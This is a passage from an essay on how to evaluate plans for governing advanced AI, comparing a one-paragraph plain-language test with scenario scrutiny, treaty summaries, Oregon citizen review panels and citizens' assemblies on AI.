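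This paragraph explains who does what and contains no jargon. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern's response to plans like this: "Then what?" With a year's lead, the United States could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, license its technology to China, or just enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. Each would be a different plan with its own dangers, and the paragraph skips the choice between them with the words "and so".

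Retraining workers is even easier to explain. The government pays for two years of training for anyone who loses a job to AI, and they find new work. The plan sounds reasonable because people who lost jobs to earlier machines did move into new kinds of work. The AI Futures Project objects that AI able to do any mental work could also do many of the new jobs. Office workers might become plumbers or take jobs where customers want a human, but there may not be enough of those jobs. Automated researchers might also soon design robots that can fix pipes. A reader could understand every word of the retraining plan and still miss this problem, because the mistake is in the comparison with earlier machines, which the paragraph doesn't need to mention.

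Then there are appeals to agreeable values, such as a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. The AI Futures Project suspects that some people who make this call have little in mind beyond "democracy good", though it accepts that others have real proposals. A bare appeal to democracy isn't a plan, so it should fail the test. But its author could easily make it pass by adding a joint laboratory in Geneva where each country has one vote. Readers could then repeat some concrete steps, but they still wouldn't know what the laboratory would do if half its members thought its latest AI was unsafe.

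A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause is a harder case, because it might be a good law. The AI Futures Project imagines an American company in 2027 whose AI makes its research fifty times faster. The company isn't sure that this AI is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to decide what the company does next, and if the AI took control, there might be no court left to hear the case. The law could still help against misuse, or as one part of a larger package. Accepting it would be a mistake only if it were treated as a plan for the whole problem, which is easy to do when it is much clearer than the alternatives.

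All four proposals rely on something readers already know about: a race, a training course, a vote or a lawsuit. The author can leave out steps that readers can fill in from experience. An author with a strange or many-layered plan has to spell out the steps, which quickly uses up the paragraph. People who screen plans by how easily they can follow them will therefore tend to favour familiar ones. This bias is worrying because superintelligence would be an unfamiliar problem.

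### What a pass is worth

Passing the test makes a plan more likely to be sound only if sound plans pass more often than unsound ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans are sound. If 80 per cent of the sound plans and 40 per cent of the unsound ones pass, 16 sound and 32 unsound plans get through. A plan that passes then has a 16 in 48 chance of being sound, or about 33 per cent, up from 20 per cent before the test.

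This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence. In the formula, the upright bar means "given that":

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound)]

With these numbers, it is (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.33.

Now suppose that sound plans are usually harder to explain, so that only 40 per cent of them pass, while 60 per cent of unsound plans do. Then 8 sound plans and 48 unsound ones pass, and passing lowers the chance that a plan is sound to 14 per cent. The 44 rejected plans include 12 sound ones, or 27 per cent, so a plan picked at random from the rejects is nearly twice as likely to be sound as one picked from those that passed.

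| Sound plans that pass | Unsound plans that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a fail | Sound plans rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% | 4 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% | 12 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. Researchers could ask a few hundred readers which plans pass, but they would also need to know which plans are sound, and nobody has tried any of them on a superintelligence.

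The rates probably also depend on where the plans come from. If a hundred newcomers to AI safety each submitted an idea, many of them would be confused, and writing a plain paragraph might expose much of the confusion. If the plans came from governments and companies with professional speechwriters, nearly all of them might pass. The test could therefore help a teacher marking essays but be nearly useless to a minister.

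Excluding a sound plan is also harder to correct than passing an unsound one. If a minister's staff use the test to decide which plans to read in full, they can spend an afternoon reading an unsound plan that passed and still reject it, but they may never look again at a sound plan that failed.

### A treaty that fits in a sentence

A defender of the test might reply that complicated plans can have simple summaries, and that a good writer could get most sound plans past the test. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a good example. With later changes, its text runs to nearly forty pages, but its aim fits in one sentence: countries will phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's harmful radiation.

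The detailed schedules cover each group of chemicals separately. The original deal required countries to cut CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam, by about half over roughly a decade. The members later tightened it, requiring richer countries to cut their consumption to a quarter of its 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, had to reach zero two years earlier. Developing countries got more time and some financial help.

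The members can also speed up the cuts without writing a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive official notice.

A reader who knew only the one-sentence aim could predict much of this. If scientists found that CFCs did more damage than they had thought, the reader would expect faster cuts. If they found another chemical that destroyed ozone, the reader would expect the members to add it to the list, which now has nearly a hundred chemicals. The reader couldn't guess the dates or the voting rule, but would rarely be wrong about the direction of a change.

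The plan has worked, too. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reports that this year's Antarctic ozone hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still as common as they were at their peak in 2000. Unusual weather made the hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the ozone layer is still on course to recover later this century.

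But the one-sentence summary stopped being accurate in 2016, when the members agreed to add HFCs, which had replaced the older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFCs were the first chemicals in the treaty that don't themselves deplete ozone. The members added them because they heat the climate. They agreed to cut HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent instead of eliminating them, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047, depending on the group of countries. Someone who relied on the one-sentence aim would have predicted that the treaty wouldn't cover HFCs.

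The campaign for this change needed its own summary. Few policymakers could picture a saving of nearly 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so scientists calculated that phasing out HFCs could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. Ministers could remember and repeat "half a degree", though they sometimes left out "up to".

### When an AI plan can be compressed like this

The ozone treaty is easy to summarize because nearly all its details serve one aim, and readers can guess them from it. Some branching AI plans are like this. "Continue if the tests show the AI is safe, and stop if they don't" has two branches, but a reader who knows the aim is safety could predict both. The plan to measure America's lead and then either race or invite inspectors is different, because its branches lead to opposite policies and a reader would have to know the rule for choosing between them.

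Short summaries also tend to lose details about power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses a report of more than fifty pages that proposes a treaty against superintelligence, and warns that it leaves out a lot. A reader who knows the treaty's aim may guess that it restricts chips and research, but is unlikely to guess that it lets a single country bomb a data centre without asking the others.

It also helps if officials can measure what they are limiting. Under the ozone treaty, they weight each chemical's quantity by how much ozone it destroys, which puts different chemicals on one scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale, where one more unit always means the same improvement. A promise to keep AI "below the dangerous level" therefore gives the direction of the policy but doesn't establish whether a particular model is legal.

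Negotiators could move the awkward numbers to an annex. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares its numbers with nuclear details that countries settle with the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of writing them into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI kept its best guesses in the main text to make it feel more concrete. An annex would make the treaty shorter and the numbers easier to update, but it wouldn't help voters judge whether the limit was low enough.

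The reply from the ozone treaty therefore works best for plans with many technical details and a single aim. It works less well for a strange idea, whose aim may be obvious while the reasoning needs ten pages, or for a plan against a problem readers have never heard of. The reply also makes the test much easier to pass. If a good summary is enough to pass, perhaps 95 per cent of sound plans will pass, but so might 90 per cent of unsound ones, since "win the race" has a good summary too. People who used the test this way would reject only one of the 20 sound plans, but a pass would raise the chance that a plan was sound from 20 per cent to just 21.

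## How could the test be run better, or replaced?

People who want to reject more bad plans can judge plans another way or demand more of the paragraph.

The main alternative to the test is scenario scrutiny, in which planners write a detailed, plausible story where their proposal works. The AI Futures Project recommended it in 2025, while preparing what became Plan A.

### Writing the story

The planner starts with the future they expect, adds their proposal and keeps asking what happens next. At each stage they check whether everyone in the story is doing what best serves their own interests, given what everyone else is doing. If a government keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, the planner has to find a reason for it to keep the promise or change the story.

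Once the story is coherent, the planner varies the assumptions. The AI Futures Project suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took longer to arrive and China had time to build its own chip supply chain.

The AI Futures Project found a hole in its own plan this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. They then realised that a solid agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed their current policy priorities. A one-paragraph plan could easily have hidden the problem. A reader could accept "The two countries agree to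 pause and inspect each other's data centres" as complete without noticing that it doesn't say who would develop the inspection equipment, or when.

Scenario scrutiny is good at exposing weak proposals, such as the retraining scheme in the previous section, but a plausible story doesn't prove that a plan is good. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably turn away a firm that doesn't have a blueprint, but having one doesn't entitle the firm to the contract.

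### What the story costs

A busy official can read a list of principles at a glance, but a story takes much longer. The AI Futures Project admits this and recommends also giving officials a short list of the main ideas. Readers of a story also can't see how sure its writers are of each part. The writers can't comfortably say that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so they pick one outcome, and readers may waste time arguing about a detail that hardly matters.

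Writing the story can also give planners false confidence, as reading an easy text can. After working out most of the plan, they may feel surer of all of it while still being confused about the parts they skipped. They may also overestimate how likely their described future is, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project thinks that fixation on one storyline may be the biggest risk, and tries to reduce it by writing several scenarios.

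The UK's Government Office for Science does something similar. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to test their policies. To make the original set in 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties, such as how fast AI would improve, and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded all but 13 as implausible, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties. It assumes no new action by the UK government, so that each department can add its own policy and see what changes.

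A planner could test a shutdown plan against two of these futures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, so companies would press governments to lift a ban on a technology that had done little harm. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks by 2030, so a ban negotiated over several years might come too late. A planner who wrote only one story could easily prepare for only one of these problems.

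Governments also don't always follow their interests. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay argued that a crude public insult from Xi Jinping to Donald Trump would change American AI policy enormously, even though both countries' incentives would stay about the same. The planner's list of "what ifs" should probably include provocations like this.

Scenario scrutiny also favours plans from people who have time to write at length. A think tank can spend months on a scenario, but a nurse with a good idea probably can't. The AI Futures Project says even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, which helps a little. But the writer also decides whose wishes matter in the scenario. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, treats the public as people for elites to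 protect and never asks what they want from AI.

### A stricter paragraph test

Planners could instead keep the paragraph and ask what readers can do with it. A stricter test might go like this:

1. The author writes at most 100 plain words that state who acts, what they do, in what order, what outcome they expect and what the main cost is.
2. Within those words, the author names the condition on which the plan most depends.
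3. People who had no part in the plan read the paragraph.
4. A critic who knows the full text asks them to predict what the plan would do in five cases.
5. The critic compares their answers with the full text.
6. The author revises the paragraph, and new readers try it on new cases.

A critic should choose the cases because the author would be tempted to pick easy ones.

The MIRI researchers' draft treaty is a good plan to try this on. According to the paragraph about it near the start of this report, members ban training with "more than a set amount of computing power", can bomb a cheat's data centres as a last resort, and keep the ban until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. Nobody has tried these five cases on real readers, so the middle column is a guess.

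| Case | What readers would probably predict | What the full text provides |
|---|---|---|
| A company wants to train a new model slightly weaker than the best of 2025 | It may | It may not, because the limit is well below that level |
| A lecturer wants to teach a cheaper way to train powerful AI | The treaty forbids it | The treaty forbids it |
| One member has credible evidence of a secret project in a country that never signed, but the others want to wait | The member has to wait | The member may attack alone |
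| Every member except China wants to raise the training limit | The limit goes up | China can veto the change |
| Half the world's leading AI scientists say they can now build superintelligence safely | Members take a vote | There is no test for when scientists know enough |

On these guesses, readers would get only the lecturer right. The paragraph also leaves out the main cost of the treaty and the condition it most depends on. A revised version could read:

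> The United States and China lead a worldwide treaty to stop anyone building AI far smarter than people. Members put nearly all AI chips in inspected buildings. They ban research into stronger AI and the training of new models as strong as 2025's best. Old models stay legal. Cheats face sanctions first, but one member alone may bomb a data centre, even in a country that never signed. Both leading countries must agree to any change, including ending the ban. Everyone waits longer for cures that stronger AI might bring. The plan fails if inspectors can't find hidden chips.

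This version is about as long as the old paragraph but much less comforting. The treaty has no test for when scientists know enough, so the most accurate description is that both leading countries must agree to end the ban. A supporter might prefer to add a test to the treaty and then describe it.

The sixth step requires new cases because the author wrote the new paragraph after seeing the old ones, so it would do well on those. For example, a critic might ask what happens when a country wants to leave. Readers of the new paragraph probably wouldn't guess that the country has to give up its large chip clusters or have them disabled. If new readers keep getting important cases wrong after several revisions, the plan doesn't fit into 100 words, and its author should say so and offer a page instead.

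Readers can also score well by guessing. Someone who answers five yes-or-no questions at random gets at least four right about 19 per cent of the time (6 ÷ 32), so one reader's good score is weak evidence that the paragraph worked. The critic should test at least ten readers and put the same questions to ten people who haven't seen the paragraph. If the readers average four correct answers and the others average two and a half, the paragraph has probably taught them something. If both groups average four, the questions were too easy.

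A high score would show that the paragraph is a faithful summary, but the plan might still fail. Scenario scrutiny is a better way to find out whether a plan would work.

### Twenty-four voters and one page

Researchers in Oregon have already used comparison groups to test short summaries of complicated proposals. Oregon voters can decide directly on proposed laws, called ballot measures, but many have little time to study them. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel studies a measure and writes a one-page statement about it, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it mails to voters.

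Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe two panels from 2012 in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*. One studied a measure on corporate tax refunds and the other a measure to allow private casinos. Each had 24 randomly chosen voters, balanced to match the electorate on characteristics such as age, education and party. The panelists spent Monday learning about the process and the measure, heard from both sides on Tuesday, questioned witnesses on Wednesday, and heard final arguments and wrote their statement on Thursday and Friday.

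Most panellists could follow the material. On the tax panel, 18 of the 24 said on Monday that they never or rarely had trouble understanding the discussion, and 22 said so on Friday. People can overrate their own understanding, but Knobloch and colleagues also checked the statements and found that the evidence supported their factual findings. The panels also included disagreement despite the limited space. In the casino statement, the panel reported that economists disagreed about the long-term effects, and gave the reasons of the 17 panellists who opposed the measure as well as the arguments for it.

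The statement also had to help voters who hadn't spent a week on the subject. Shortly before the election, the researchers divided 400 Oregon voters into four groups. One group read the panel's statement on the tax measure, one read paid arguments from both sides, one read the official explanation and cost estimate, and one read nothing extra. All the voters then answered ten factual questions. Those who had read the panel's statement got about twice as many right as those who had read nothing extra.

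That result now looks unusually good. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 panels in five states between 2010 and 2018, covering 10,872 voters and 82 factual claims. People who hadn't read a panel's statement judged 44 per cent of the claims correctly. Reading one raised that by about 10 percentage points according to one sentence in the paper and about 16 according to another, and the smaller figure fits the paper's other numbers better. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

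The gain was small on average and varied a lot between claims. Of the 69 claims with enough data to test individually, people did significantly better on 33 after reading the statement and significantly worse on three. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements remained significant and none of the declines did. So a page by ordinary voters usually helps a bit, but whoever writes one should still test it on readers.

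Many voters never read the statements. In a 2012 survey, 53 per cent of those who had voted said they had read the statement on casinos, and 44 per cent the one on taxes. It is also unclear how much the statements affect votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018) reports an experiment in which reading a statement changed how people intended to vote, but its telephone survey gave some mixed results.

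An AI plan would be harder for a panel than a casino measure. The panel would have to deal with disputed forecasts, and voters would need to predict what a treaty would do in a crisis as well as recall facts about it. But as in the Oregon review, people without a stake in the plan could write the summary, and researchers could compare its readers with people who haven't seen it. The main obstacle may be money. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026), the state commission in charge of the review has to check before each general election whether it can afford to do its work.

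### What citizens' assemblies have asked for

Citizens' assemblies also bring together randomly chosen people, but they usually write their own recommendations instead of explaining someone else's proposal. Several such groups have considered AI since 2024.

The organisers of a November 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 people and chose 40 of the 177 who were willing and available. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the 40 members spent two days learning about AI and identifying the main issues, and two more writing proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted limits on what AI can decide on its own.

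By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably. They may simply have learned more about it, but an AI research centre organised the assembly and one of its professors gave the main introduction. However, participants rated the centre's neutrality very highly.

Another assembly met in Snohomish County, Washington, in spring 2026 to advise the county on its own use of AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* says the members worked for roughly 40 hours over three weekends. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the 29 members included people who worked with AI every day and people who wanted the county to stop using it. Each recommendation needed 80 per cent support, and 35 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and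 a new oversight board to classify AI systems by risk.

They also argued about details that planners might have left to experts. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others thought the limit should be 5 per cent. A recommendation to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79 per cent of the vote and failed, by a single vote if all 29 members voted.

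The organisers strongly influenced what the assembly discussed. Some members wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering them back to what the county directly controls. A few wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. An assembly on superintelligence could have the same problem if its organisers offered only a shutdown or Plan A and some members wanted neither.

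Other groups have asked for similar protections. A jury of 24 people in Ireland discussed AI in healthcare in late 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were open to riskier uses in areas such as medicine and finance, with safeguards like requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

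These groups show that ordinary people can write sensible rules for AI after a few days' work. But the organisers mostly asked them about uses of AI in daily life and public services, and none asked them to judge a whole plan for superintelligence. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can set norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. An assembly on the MIRI researchers' treaty could therefore reasonably decide whether one country may bomb another's data centre without asking anyone first, and leave the number of operations to engineers.

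Assemblies are also slow to organise, and AI is developing quickly. Landemore suggests starting with a worldwide consultation through the AI chatbots that more than a billion people already use, which could produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions and, if there were time, in citizens' assemblies around the world. An obvious worry is that AI companies would be running a consultation about how to control AI. Landemore accepts that a summary written by chatbots could also understate the differences between cultures, which is one reason to include the slower stages.

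### Paragraph, page and full text

Planners can publish a paragraph for busy voters, a page for people who want the main arguments, and the full text for negotiators and critics. The Oregon experiments suggest that adding a page helps. On the five measures that Gastil and colleagues could compare, people who read the official voter guide answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, while those who also read the panel's page answered about 60 per cent.

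The versions need to agree, though. The Swiss report's executive summary describes the proposals on work as anticipating the effects on jobs and supporting career transitions. A business owner who read only the summary wouldn't learn about the proposed tax on AI providers, which is probably the most controversial proposal. The summary also lists the total as 20 proposals, but only 19 are numbered in the English translation of the full list.

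Someone other than the author should therefore check the paragraph, the page and the full text against each other in two ways. The first is to find the passages on the page and in the full text that support each sentence of the paragraph, which catches false claims. The second is to list the provisions of the full text that could change a voter's mind, then look for all of them on the page and the most important ones in the paragraph. This catches omissions such as the missing tax, which the first check would have missed.

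Planners should also say which version counts if two of them conflict. According to the Swiss report, the French wording is authoritative because it is the only version the participants approved. For a treaty, the full text would have to count, but voters who had approved a misleading paragraph would have a fair complaint. Whoever amends the treaty should recheck the shorter versions, because a good summary can go out of date. The one-sentence account of the ozone treaty did so when the treaty's members added HFCs in 2016. A date on the paragraph would at least show readers which version of the treaty it describes.
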